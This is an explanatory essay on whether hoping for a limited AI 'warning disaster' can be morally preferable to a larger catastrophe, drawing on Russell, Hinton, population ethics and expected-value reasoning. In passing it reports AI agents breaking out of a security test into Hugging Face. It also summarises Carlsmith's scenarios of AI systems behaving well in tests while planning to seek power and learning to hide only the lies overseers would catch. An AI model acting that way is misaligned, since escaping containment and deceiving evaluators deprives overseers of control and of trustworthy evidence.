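# Hoping for a Warning Disaster: Whether a Smaller Catastrophe Can Be Morally Preferable to a Larger One

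## What does it mean to wish for a warning disaster?

A warning disaster is a limited catastrophe that makes people act to prevent a larger one. Writers on artificial intelligence often call it a "warning shot", and the idea also comes up in discussions of nuclear weapons, nuclear power and pandemics. Some people argue that a disaster killing thousands or tens of thousands would be the better outcome if it led society to prevent one that would kill far more people, or in the extreme case everyone.

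Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has repeated in public a version of this argument that he attributes to the head of a leading AI company. He described their private conversation at least four times between December 2025 and the summer of 2026, most fully in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast episode of 4 December. Russell said the executive saw two possibilities: a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, where a Soviet nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, or "a much worse disaster where we just lose control altogether". The executive had talked to governments about regulating AI and had concluded that they would not do it unless a Chernobyl-scale disaster changed their minds, so he regarded one as the best case.

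NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell, at a summit in India in February 2026, said one chief executive had told him that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell explained that this "would get governments to regulate". On a podcast in mid-2026, which Gardels quotes at length in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell described the alternative that the executive feared, in which governments do not intervene and a "much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" happens later.

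Russell's four accounts of the executive's remark amount to one piece of second-hand testimony, and their wording varies. Russell will not name the executive, so nobody can ask the man what he meant. In most versions the disaster is the "best case". In Whitworth's (2025) interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, it is "the best we can hope for", which is closer to a wish, though Russell immediately added that it would not be pleasant. The host of the mid-2026 podcast went much further. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman wrote of an entire industry "hoping for a survivable catastrophe". That is Gilman's interpretation of Russell's account, which reported only how one person ranked two outcomes.

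Russell's own view is less clear. On the December podcast he said he saw the same two possibilities as the executive. Yet in India he appealed to governments to recognise the risks early and set acceptable levels for them, which would be odd if he thought only a disaster could make them act.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's neural networks, made a similar-sounding remark in November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", he told *The Guardian*, and he thought it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". By "people" he meant "world leaders other than Trump", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, which dates the interview to 3 November, gives two examples of the kind of disaster he meant: an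 AI-assisted cyberattack on the power supply and a week-long breakdown of the financial system. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, quotes Hinton as thinking that "we could recover from it".

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hinton compared the episode to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, according to *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026). The next step up in his comparison would be an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

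But Hinton was making a hedged prediction, and a person can expect a disaster, and expect some good to come of it, without wanting it. Some AI companies apparently expect a similar sequence and dread both the disaster and its consequences. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN cites an *Axios* report of October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster that would push governments to impose strict limits on the technology. UNIAN adds that company leaders fear such an event partly because it could damage AI's reputation as Chernobyl damaged that of nuclear power.

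### How large is "Chernobyl-scale"?

Two people can agree that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case while imagining death tolls that differ a thousandfold. The explosion at Chernobyl and the acute radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 people within months. The projection of about 4,000 eventual deaths covers the people with the heaviest exposure, such as clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. Estimates that also include people elsewhere in Europe, who received much smaller doses, run into the tens of thousands. These estimates are disputed because nobody can distinguish the extra cancers from the far greater number that would have occurred anyway. The total therefore depends on an assumption about how much harm a very small dose does, multiplied across a very large population.

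Russell has used both of the higher figures. On The Diary Of A CEO he spoke of "maybe tens of thousands" of indirect deaths; to Gilman he gave around four thousand. (His figure for the cost hardly changes: a trillion dollars or more.)

The range is wider still for AI. Russell described four scenarios to Whitworth: a coordinated trading attack that sets off a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications around the world, a war or civil conflict that starts because an AI system has manipulated opinion, and a small engineered pandemic. Any of these, he said, could cause "thousands or millions of deaths", directly or through economic collapse. In the conversation with Gilman, he compared Chernobyl with Covid, which he put at 20 million deaths and 16 trillion dollars. That death toll is five thousand times the one he had just given for Chernobyl. Someone who could accept the lower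 number of deaths in exchange for regulation might well not accept the higher one.

Hinton gives no death toll for his blackout, though it would presumably kill people. Russell, describing a similar attack on a power grid, expected deaths among people who rely on hospitals, deliveries of medicine and other services that would stop. The number of deaths would depend on the country, the season and how long the blackout lasted, and investigators would have as much trouble attributing deaths to it as epidemiologists have had attributing deaths to Chernobyl.

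A worse problem is that the executive seems to use "Chernobyl-scale" to mean large enough to make governments regulate but small enough for the world to survive. If so, the claim that such a disaster would bring regulation is true by definition, and it gives no reason to think that 4,000 deaths would be enough, or 40,000. Even if Chernobyl led to safer reactors, that would be evidence about only one accident in one industry.

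The size of the warning disaster also matters morally. If banks closed for a week, nobody died, and a good law followed, few people would agonise over whether the closure had been worth it. The question becomes difficult when the disaster that leads to the law kills several thousand people who did not agree to die for it.

### A smaller disaster instead of a larger one, or only a better chance

In the executive's version, either the smaller disaster happens and prevents the larger one, or the larger one happens. If the smaller disaster would kill 10,000 people and the larger one 10 million, anyone who accepts that deaths can be compared by number will find it hard to prefer the larger disaster.

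Now suppose that the smaller disaster only lowers the chance of the larger one. Say the chance that 10 million people die is 20 per cent without a warning and 15 per cent with one. Out of a hundred worlds in which the warning disaster takes place, there are 80 in which the larger catastrophe was never going to happen, so the 10,000 died without preventing anything. In 15 it happens anyway, on top of the first. In the remaining five the warning prevents it. The gamble may still be worth taking, because it prevents 10 million deaths in each of those five worlds, but it leaves people worse off in the other 95.

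These comparisons are easy to confuse. The either-or version is the most intuitively appealing because it assumes that the warning disaster guarantees the larger number of people will live. In practice nobody has that guarantee. Hinton said that his blackout "may" be enough, and any honest claim about a future disaster needs a similar qualification.

The executive's either-or leaves out better possibilities, and a Chernobyl is the best case only if all of them are ruled out. Governments might regulate AI without a disaster to prompt them. The technology might stall for a while. Russell told Whitworth that he saw a 75 per cent chance of the AI investment bubble bursting, and that he hoped the world would use the resulting "decade of respite" to redirect the work towards safe systems. Companies might also build very powerful AI without catastrophe, which is the likelier result if the industry's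 own figures are taken at face value. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, Elon Musk at 20 and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at 10. Those odds are appalling, but they still leave at least a 75 per cent chance of something better than a Chernobyl followed by regulation.

The executive may have had his reasons for doing so, since on Russell's account he had tried to persuade governments and failed. His despair about them may be well founded, but it is a political forecast. The moral ranking depends on that forecast, and if it is wrong, he made the wrong comparison.

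### Judging, hoping, being glad, allowing, causing

"Wishing for" a warning disaster can refer to at least five stances. Suppose a cyberattack blacks out a country for three weeks, 10,000 people die, and the shock leads to laws that make a far deadlier loss of control over AI less likely.

A person can judge that the outcome with the blackout and the laws is better than the one with neither, without wanting the blackout to happen. A historian makes the same kind of ranking when asking whether a short war in one decade would have been preferable to a long war in the next. The executive's "best case" is most naturally read as a judgement of this kind, which fits Whitworth's report that the same man is worried about a Chernobyl-level event.

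Someone who hopes for the blackout also wants it to happen and is a little disappointed each month that it does not. The desire may be entirely instrumental, in that the person wants the blackout only for the laws it would bring and would be relieved to get them some other way. It is still a desire for an event that consists largely of people dying. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, refuses to hope for disasters.

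Being glad afterwards that the blackout happened is different again, because by then nobody's attitude can cause more deaths. Looking back, a person can see that the laws passed but can never see the catastrophe they were meant to prevent, and so cannot be sure there was anything to be glad of. A person can also be glad of what followed a disaster without being glad that it happened. A mother may be proud of a safety law named after her son, and it would be grotesque to infer that she is glad he died.

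The last two stances are forms of conduct, not just attitudes. An engineer allows the disaster if she discovers the flaw that the attackers will use and says nothing because she thinks the country needs a fright. She causes it if she launches the attack herself. In both cases, 10,000 people die who would have lived had she acted otherwise.

Some people are better placed than others to act on their attitude toward a warning disaster. Hinton left Google in 2023 and can do little about next year's blackout except warn of it. The executive runs one of the companies whose systems might produce either disaster. Nothing in Russell's accounts suggests that the executive would let one happen on purpose; he reportedly feels trapped, since investors would replace any chief executive who pulled out of the race. But if someone in that position went from judging the smaller disaster preferable to hoping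 for it, the hope could influence his decisions about safety budgets and release dates without anyone choosing a catastrophe.

How much the five stances differ morally depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's wellbeing, with each person counting equally. If the blackout leaves people better off overall, no further rule forbids a utilitarian to hope for it, allow it or even cause it. Any reason for restraint has to come from the facts about whether the laws would follow, whether they would work, and whether a less harmful warning would do.

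People who believe in moral constraints think that some ways of treating people, above all killing them, are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome. They can therefore agree with a utilitarian about which world is better and still think the engineer who launched the attack wronged everyone it killed. Many of them also think causing a death is worse than allowing one, so they see the engineer who only kept silent as a separate and harder case.

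## Is a disaster that kills fewer people always the lesser evil?

People who prefer a warning disaster to a larger catastrophe usually assume that a disaster is worse the more people it kills, but some philosophers reject that assumption. To test it, suppose that exactly one of two disasters will happen. One kills 30,000 people and the other kills 3 million, each victim loses roughly as much as any other, and nobody causes either disaster. No real warning disaster offers such a simple trade, but if the smaller disaster is not the lesser evil even here, the executive's "best case" fails regardless of the politics of regulation.

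### When the same people would die anyway

If a flood will drown either a low-lying district of 30,000 people or the whole city of 3 million, including that district, the people in the district die either way. The smaller flood spares the other 2,970,000 and leaves nobody worse off than the larger one would, so a person can prefer it without adding up deaths or weighing one person's life against another's.

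Even philosophers who think that numbers do not matter can accept this. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes a "numbers skeptic" who denies that a rescuer must save the larger of two separate groups. The skeptic still believes that a rescuer who can save both A and B ought not to save A alone, because saving both is better for B and worse for nobody.

Human extinction resembles the flood, because a catastrophe that killed everyone alive would also kill the 30,000 who would have died in the warning disaster. The warning would leave those people no worse off only if the two disasters would strike at the same time. If the warning came in 2027 and extinction would have come in 2047, the warning would take up to twenty years of life from each of its victims, and they would have a complaint that the people of the low-lying district lack.

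If the larger catastrophe killed 3 million people, few of the smaller disaster's victims would usually be among them. If both disasters struck at random among the world's eight billion people, only about eleven of the smaller one's 30,000 victims would also have died in the larger one. So in most realistic comparisons, the smaller disaster kills people who would otherwise have lived.

### When different people would die

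If the 30,000 live in one country and the 3 million in another, a utilitarian still finds the comparison easy. Each death takes away the good that the rest of that person's life would have contained, and these losses add up, so with typical victims the larger disaster destroys about a hundred times as much. The victims' ages could matter, because a utilitarian counts lost wellbeing rather than deaths. If the 30,000 were children with 70 years ahead of them, they would lose 2.1 million years of life. The smaller disaster would then be worse only if the 3 million were so old or ill that they had, on average, less than nine months left.

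The American philosopher John Taurek thought this sum measured nothing that matters. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think Taurek ought to save the five because five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for David if David dies, and worse for each of the five if they die. Nobody suffers five deaths, and the loss to each of the five is no greater because four others die as well.

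Taurek would save five valuable objects from a burning house rather than one, because five are worth more to him. He thinks it is a mistake to treat people that way. He wants to rescue a person because of how much that person's life matters to the person who would lose it. If he could save either five people or one, the one would stand to lose as much as any of the five. So Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Sanders applies the argument to one person against ten billion and finds that it still leads to a coin toss.

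Taurek would therefore toss a coin between the 30,000 and the 3 million. His argument also applies to people who have no drug to give out and are only judging the two disasters. He thinks each disaster is worse for the people who would die in it, and neither is worse overall. He would see no moral fault in a woman who hoped for the larger disaster because her children live in the smaller city. On his view, calling a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case is incomplete without saying whom it is best for.

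Taurek does allow some public officials to consider the numbers. If a coast guard captain can reach only one end of a volcanic island in time, he may have a duty to sail to the end where more people are waiting. Taurek bases that duty on a policy that all the islanders could have accepted in advance. None of them knew then where they would be, so the policy gave each of them the best chance of rescue. The argument fails for people who have always known that they live at the less populated end.

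### Parfit's case for adding

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit replied the following year in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Taurek had remarked that many people's mild headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. Parfit agreed, but argued that the headaches still amount to more suffering. A person who has fifty headaches in a year suffers more than a person who has one, although no one feels all fifty at once. If suffering adds up across the days of one life, why should it not add up across people? Someone who insists that a sum of pain must be felt by a single person could equally insist that it must be felt at a single moment, and then a brief enough pain would hardly matter, however intense it was.

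The same applies to deaths. When 3 million people each lose a life, the loss is greater than when 30,000 do, even though no one person suffers the total. Parfit also rejected the charge that counting shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Rescuers who save the larger group give every person in both groups the same weight, so the larger group has more weight in total.

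Taurek also argues from what David may do for himself. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the five, and Taurek infers that anyone else who owned it could give it to David. Parfit answers that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, a reason that a stranger doesn't have. Taurek thinks a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, so his inference commits him to saying that a third party who would lose nothing by saving either may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this conclusion, but few other people will.

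Parfit grants that tossing a coin has the merit of giving the smaller group a chance, but he thinks the larger number of lives outweighs that. It is bad luck to be one of the few, and a coin toss only moves the bad luck to other people. He also sees no moral defect in David for wanting to live, since a person can blamelessly want the worse of two outcomes if the better one would demand too great a sacrifice of him. Likewise, the woman with children in the smaller city can be forgiven for her hope, even though the disaster she hopes for is worse.

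Parfit shows that adding up different people's losses makes sense, but he does not prove that everyone has to care about the total. A follower of Taurek could admit that 3 million deaths involve more loss than 30,000 and still deny that the extra loss gives anyone a reason to prefer the smaller disaster. But she faces a different problem if she also believes, as nearly everyone does, that a greater harm to one person matters more than a lesser harm to another.

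Otsuka illustrates the trouble with an example in which a disease has paralysed all four limbs of four people and a rescuer has three pills. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills do nothing for them. The fourth person regains one limb for each pill, up to three. If the fourth person has any of the pills, it is better to move one to somebody who would regain two limbs from it, since it restores only one of his. Repeating this step leaves each of the first three people with a pill. But the fourth person would regain three limbs if he had all the pills, and nobody else can regain more than two. When claims are compared one against one, his is therefore the strongest, and he should have all three pills. This returns the rescuer to where she started, and the cycle can repeat forever. She can end it by counting the three people's claims together or by giving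 up comparing harms one against one. The second option would bring her close to Taurek's verdict about the arm and the life.

### Counting without adding

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, both critics of utilitarianism, share Taurek's distrust of adding up losses across people, but they argue that a rescuer can justify saving the larger number by balancing people against one another. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) sets out their reasoning with three patients. Alan needs all of a medicine, and Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were ill, their claims would balance and the rescuer could save either. Christine's claim breaks the tie. Scanlon argues that if the rescuer could still treat the choice as even, she would be deciding exactly as she would if Christine weren't there, and would not be giving Christine's life the same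 importance as the others'.

Applying the argument to the two disasters means matching each of the 30,000 with one of the 3 million. That leaves 2,970,000 people with nobody to balance them, so a rescuer who can prevent only one disaster should prevent the larger. Scanlon rejects a lottery weighted by group size, which would give the 30,000 about one chance in a hundred of being saved. He thinks that a rescuer who has given full weight to the reason for saving each person has no reason to decide by lottery instead.

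Doggett objects that Christine does make a difference on the permissive view, because a rescuer who chooses to save Bob must then save Christine too. And if a fourth patient, Diane, joined Bob and Christine, Kamm and Scanlon would still tell the rescuer to save the same group, yet nobody concludes that they ignore Diane.

Doggett's point about Diane becomes awkward when the groups are large, because one extra victim is enough to break the tie. If the smaller disaster kills 30,000 people, the argument gives the same answer whether the larger one kills 30,001 or 3 million. It ranks the disasters without measuring the difference between them, and that difference matters if a warning only lowers the chance of the larger one. The argument is also about whom to rescue, so someone could accept it and still decline to say that the smaller disaster is the better outcome. But it would be odd to think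 that a rescuer must prevent the larger disaster and yet be indifferent about which one happens when no rescuer is available.

One compromise is to count both fairness and numbers. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor would toss a coin to choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, because the value of giving everyone an equal chance may exceed the value of one extra life. He would have no reason to toss it if the choice were between 30,000 people and 3 million.

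### When the larger disaster does not kill

Adding up harms becomes harder to defend when one disaster kills people and the other only inconveniences them. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, tries to say when to stop adding. He starts from two common judgements: that it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but also right to save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm. His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is to add up people's claims to help, each weighted by its strength, but to leave out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side.

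*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) gives the test for leaving a claim out. A lesser harm counts against a stranger's death only if the person facing it, caring about themselves as much as morality permits, could decently put themselves ahead of the stranger who will otherwise die. Someone facing paraplegia could, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of day-long headaches can, because someone facing a headache could not decently put themselves first.

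For the 30,000 and the 3 million this changes nothing. Every claim is a claim to go on living, all of them count, and the smaller disaster is better. It does matter for Hinton's week-long breakdown of the financial system. Suppose that the choice lay between a disaster that killed 30,000 people and a breakdown that kept 3 billion people from their money for a week, with no lasting harm to anyone. A utilitarian has to allow that enough frustration could add up to something worse than the deaths. Voorhoeve can say that the frustration does not count at all against somebody's life, however many people share it. (A real breakdown would probably kill some people, and their claims would count in full.)

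Many people seem to agree with Voorhoeve. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at his university and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, which asked whether enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could outweigh one death. About 64 per cent said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, 31 per cent said no to both, and only 4 per cent said yes to both, as a utilitarian would. He does not claim that the respondents represent anyone else, and he suspects that people interested in the puzzle were more likely to answer. His theory is also too narrow to fully cover a warning disaster, because he limits it to public action against natural harms whose outcomes are certain.

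Limited aggregation also has technical problems. Joe Horton has argued that such views face a fatal dilemma, which Hart sets out and tries to defuse in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On some versions, two groups that would each lose to a rival group can win when they are combined and compared with their rivals combined. Small harms are a problem even as tie-breakers. If two disasters would each kill 30,000 different people and one would also give somebody a sore throat, should the sore throat settle which is worse? In *How to count sore throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) discuss the choice between two single lives and defend tossing a coin, because letting a sore throat decide would deprive one person of an even chance of living. They add that this explanation creates new problem cases for theories of aggregation. None of these difficulties affects a comparison between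 one number of deaths and a hundred times as many.

### When nobody would be left

Human extinction is the most extreme case of a larger catastrophe. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war with survivors or the one between that war and extinction.

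With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause another 80 million. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Schubert (2018) recalls in *Psychology of existential risk* that Parfit expected most people to consider the first difference greater, because they would think of the individuals who die and suffer. Parfit himself thought the second difference was very much greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If their descendants kept up a population of one billion for only a million years and lived to 80, about 12.5 trillion people would live who would otherwise never exist, more than 1,500 times as many as the war had killed.

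Whether the absence of future generations is a loss depends on whether possible people count morally. On the total view, an additional happy life makes the world better, so extinction prevents nearly all the value that could have existed. Parfit identified a notorious problem with this view. It implies that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist miss nothing. Extinction is then terrible because of the people it kills and what the last of them would suffer, but the absence of people afterwards harms nobody.

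Person-affecting views have trouble explaining whom a warning disaster would benefit when the larger catastrophe is far off. Suppose the catastrophe lies 100 years ahead, so that almost everyone it would kill has yet to be born. A warning disaster now would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so a century later the population would consist largely of different individuals. Most of the people who would have died in the catastrophe would never exist, and it is hard to see how the warning could be better for them. Taken strictly, person-affecting views imply that preventing a distant catastrophe benefits almost nobody. Most philosophers take this as a reason to loosen the views, for instance by counting the harm to whoever will be alive at the time.

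This dispute makes little difference to the executive's comparison. If the choice really were between 30,000 deaths and the deaths of everyone now alive, killing everyone would be far worse even if future people counted for nothing. Future people matter more to the comparison when the warning disaster is itself enormous. If only people now alive count, a war that killed four billion of them and so prevented extinction would kill as many people as it saved. On the total view, the war would be by far the lesser evil, provided that the future was worth having and not one of lasting misery.

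### What people say about very large death tolls

Psychologists tested Parfit's guess about most people and found support for it. In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of humanity and one that killed everyone. They then said whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third was worse. Participants wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw the plain version of the question thought the step to extinction was worse.

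Small changes to the scenario had a large effect on the answers. The share of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad rose to nearly half when the victims were zebras, and to about the same level when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It also rose when participants were prompted to think about the long-term consequences, and reached about three-quarters when they were told that survivors would build a far better world than today's. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and don't consider the long term.

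An older set of experiments found that concern levels off well before death tolls reach the scale of extinction. David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a grant of 10 million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The requirement rose elevenfold, apparently because each life seemed to matter less when more people were at risk. In another experiment, participants thought it less valuable to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees in a camp of 250,000 than in a camp of 11,000.

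Some of this may be sensible. A grant-maker could reasonably expect money to do more good where more people are in danger, because cheaper ways of saving lives may be available there. But 4,500 refugees who die in a big camp lose as much as they would in a small one, and anyone who feels that 3 million deaths are only a little worse than 30,000 has reason to distrust that feeling. Such findings can discredit intuitions about large numbers, but they cannot refute Taurek, because he would toss a coin even to decide between saving five people and saving one, and nobody has trouble picturing so few victims.

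The extinction study has a similar limit. Participants' original answers are poor evidence that the future does not matter, because many had not considered it and the answers changed when they did. But a survey cannot refute a philosopher who has considered the future and still argues that people who never exist lose nothing.

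## When would a warning disaster save more lives than it costs?

A real warning disaster kills people for certain and only changes the odds of a larger catastrophe. To see when it would save lives overall, let n be the number of people it kills and N the number the larger catastrophe would kill. Let p be the chance of the larger catastrophe without the warning disaster, and q the chance with it.

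### The break-even point

The standard way to compare gambles with lives is by expected deaths: multiply the deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then add up the results. Without a warning, expected deaths come to pN. With one, n people die for certain and the larger catastrophe contributes another qN. The warning disaster lowers expected deaths only if n + qN is smaller than pN, which is the same as

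p − q > n/N

A warning disaster saves more lives than it takes if it lowers the probability of the larger catastrophe by more than its own death toll divided by that of the larger catastrophe. Suppose the warning disaster kills 30,000 people. If the larger catastrophe would kill 100,000, its probability must fall by more than 30 percentage points. If it would kill 1 million, the fall must exceed 3 points. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, a fall of about 1 in 267,000 is enough.

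If a larger catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, a warning disaster that kills 30,000 can be expected to save more lives than it takes only if the larger one was more than 30 per cent likely, since the response can at most eliminate that risk. If the larger catastrophe would kill a million and was 5 per cent likely, the response to the same warning has to remove more than three-fifths of the risk.

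The size of the warning disaster matters just as much. If the larger catastrophe would kill everyone, a warning disaster that killed as many people as Chernobyl (4,000, on Russell's lower figure) must lower the chance of that catastrophe by only 1 in 2 million to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. One that killed as many as Covid (20 million) must lower it by 1 in 400. If the larger catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the Covid-sized disaster must lower its chance by 20 percentage points, which would be a very large effect for any law.

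The formula gives every death the same weight, regardless of the victim's age or when the death occurs. It also leaves out the other effects of the response. If strict rules delayed a medical technology and patients died waiting for it, n would have to include their deaths.

### Why an early warning is worth more

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that early warnings about AI are better than late ones, other things equal. By warnings he means cases where people catch AI systems lying, breaking out of test environments or acquiring resources without permission, not mass deaths. Early systems are weaker and easier to control, and an early warning gives researchers and governments more time to respond. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* similarly thought that faster progress is more dangerous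 because it gives society less time to adapt.

The point about time applies to lethal warnings too. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 1 million people has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next twenty years, spread evenly at one percentage point a year. A smaller disaster kills 30,000 people and leads to a law that takes five years to come into force and then halves the remaining risk. If the disaster happens at the start, the law covers fifteen years and removes 7.5 points of risk, well above the 3 points needed to offset the 30,000 deaths. If it happens in year ten, the law covers only five years and removes 2.5 points, so the disaster kills more people than the law can be expected to save.

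A warning can come too early to be useful. Carlsmith worries most about an AI system that acts well in tests while planning to seek power once people release it. Only a fairly sophisticated system could do that, so after an accident with a much simpler one, people might learn to prevent the wrong thing.

Carlsmith also doubts that plentiful warnings would be enough, because people can recognise a problem without solving it. For example, if engineers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misconduct people would detect, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. Developers might then conclude that they had fixed the fault. Even if everyone knew about the danger, some developers would press on for profit or to stay ahead, and their rivals would feel pressure to follow. Carlsmith compares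 this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

These are all reasons to expect q to stay close to p. The worry about hidden misconduct is weaker when a disaster has killed thousands of people, since nobody could overlook that. But the disaster doesn't solve the engineering problem, and a company that expects its rivals to continue has much the same incentives just after a disaster as it did before.

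### When the response makes things worse

People can also react to a disaster in ways that raise the risk of a larger one. Suppose the response has a chance g of helping, in which case it lowers the risk by d percentage points, and a chance b of backfiring, in which case it raises the risk by u points. Otherwise it changes nothing. The average fall in risk, p − q, is then gd − bu, and the break-even condition becomes

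gd − bu > n/N

If the response to a warning disaster has a 40 per cent chance of lowering the risk of a larger one by 10 percentage points and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 10, the risk falls by 2 points on average. When a million lives are at stake, that saves an average of 20,000 people, so a warning that kills 30,000 takes more lives than it saves, even though the response is twice as likely to help as to harm. When everyone's life is at stake, the same warning saves far more people than it kills, on average.

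If the two chances are swapped, so that the response is twice as likely to harm as to help, the risk rises by 2 percentage points on average. The warning disaster then increases expected deaths whatever the value of N, and the increase grows with N. With eight billion lives at stake, expected deaths rise by 160 million, on top of the 30,000 from the warning itself. When the possible catastrophe is extinction, deaths in the warning hardly affect the total, which depends almost entirely on whether the response makes extinction more or less likely.

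Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an immediate halt to work on more powerful general-purpose AI, expects the response to a warning disaster to go badly. He has in mind a sudden event that people widely blame on AI and that kills at least a few hundred people, about a tenth of the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thinks a good outcome requires many separate things to be right, including which company is ahead, which research gets done and what the rules prohibit, so a large random shock is more likely to break something that is already right than to fix something that is wrong. Fear might make people take the subject seriously, but it would not help them understand the problem.

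He suggests several ways this could happen. The countries that regulate most strictly may be those with the most careful developers, which would let reckless developers elsewhere gain ground. Frightened politicians may pass bad rules that are hard to repeal, or take over the technology and build it themselves. Researchers may resent the backlash and turn against safety work. Governments might even conclude from the disaster that AI is so powerful that they need to invest far more in it.

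*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, gives another example. A terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies respond that the real danger was always the wrong people having the technology, so they must be allowed to quickly build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Everybody takes the disaster seriously, but the risk of losing control of a more powerful system goes up.

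Bensinger's argument is weakest in its use of the word "random". People target their response to a disaster, though often badly, and an accident gives them information about what went wrong. When someone objected that a warning is specific, useful evidence, he agreed that it wasn't random but still thought its effects might go in unexpected directions. That more modest claim doesn't establish that most responses do harm.

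The argument also depends on how good the prospects were beforehand. Bensinger once imagined a warning in 2023, in a world where AI as capable as humans would arrive in 2050 and have only a 1 per cent chance of turning out well. He gave the warning an 85 per cent chance of having no major effect, a 12 per cent chance of making things a lot worse and a 3 per cent chance of making them a lot better, though he called his numbers unreliable. Such a warning could improve the overall chance of success even though it was more likely to do harm than good. A bad response could remove at most the existing 1 percentage point, so a 12 per cent chance of a bad response lowers the overall chance of success by at most 0.12 points. A 3 per cent chance of a good response makes up for that if "a lot better" means more than a 5 per cent chance of success.

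Bensinger accepts that people who think they are almost certainly doomed may have to gamble on large, unpredictable changes. But someone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe has three times as much room for things to get worse as to get better. So whether the same shock is a reasonable gamble or a foolish one could depend on how likely someone already thinks catastrophe is.

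Bensinger describes a warning disaster that would probably help, though he doesn't expect anything like it. It would be an accident with a narrow AI system, at least twenty years before anyone could build a far more capable one. The accident would let serious people discuss frightening possibilities without embarrassment, and it would slow development by perhaps five years.

### A good effect can be bad news

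A warning disaster can lower the risk of a larger catastrophe and also be evidence that the risk is higher than people thought. Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous technology has a 50 per cent chance of producing a warning disaster, and a safe one has a 2 per cent chance, since safe technologies have accidents too. Only a dangerous technology can cause the larger catastrophe. The chance that it does is 50 per cent without a warning disaster and 30 per cent after one, because people respond.

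The result is easiest to see by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit this description.

| | Warning disaster | No warning disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is dangerous | 100 worlds | 100 worlds |
| Technology is safe | 16 worlds | 784 worlds |
| Total | 116 worlds | 884 worlds |
| Larger catastrophe follows | 30 worlds | 50 worlds |
| Risk of the larger catastrophe | 26% | 6% |

People who have just lived through a warning disaster should think the larger catastrophe more than four times as likely as people who have not, because such a disaster usually happens in a world where the technology was dangerous all along. The warning still reduces their risk, since the larger catastrophe follows in 30 of the 116 worlds and would have followed in 50 if nobody had responded.

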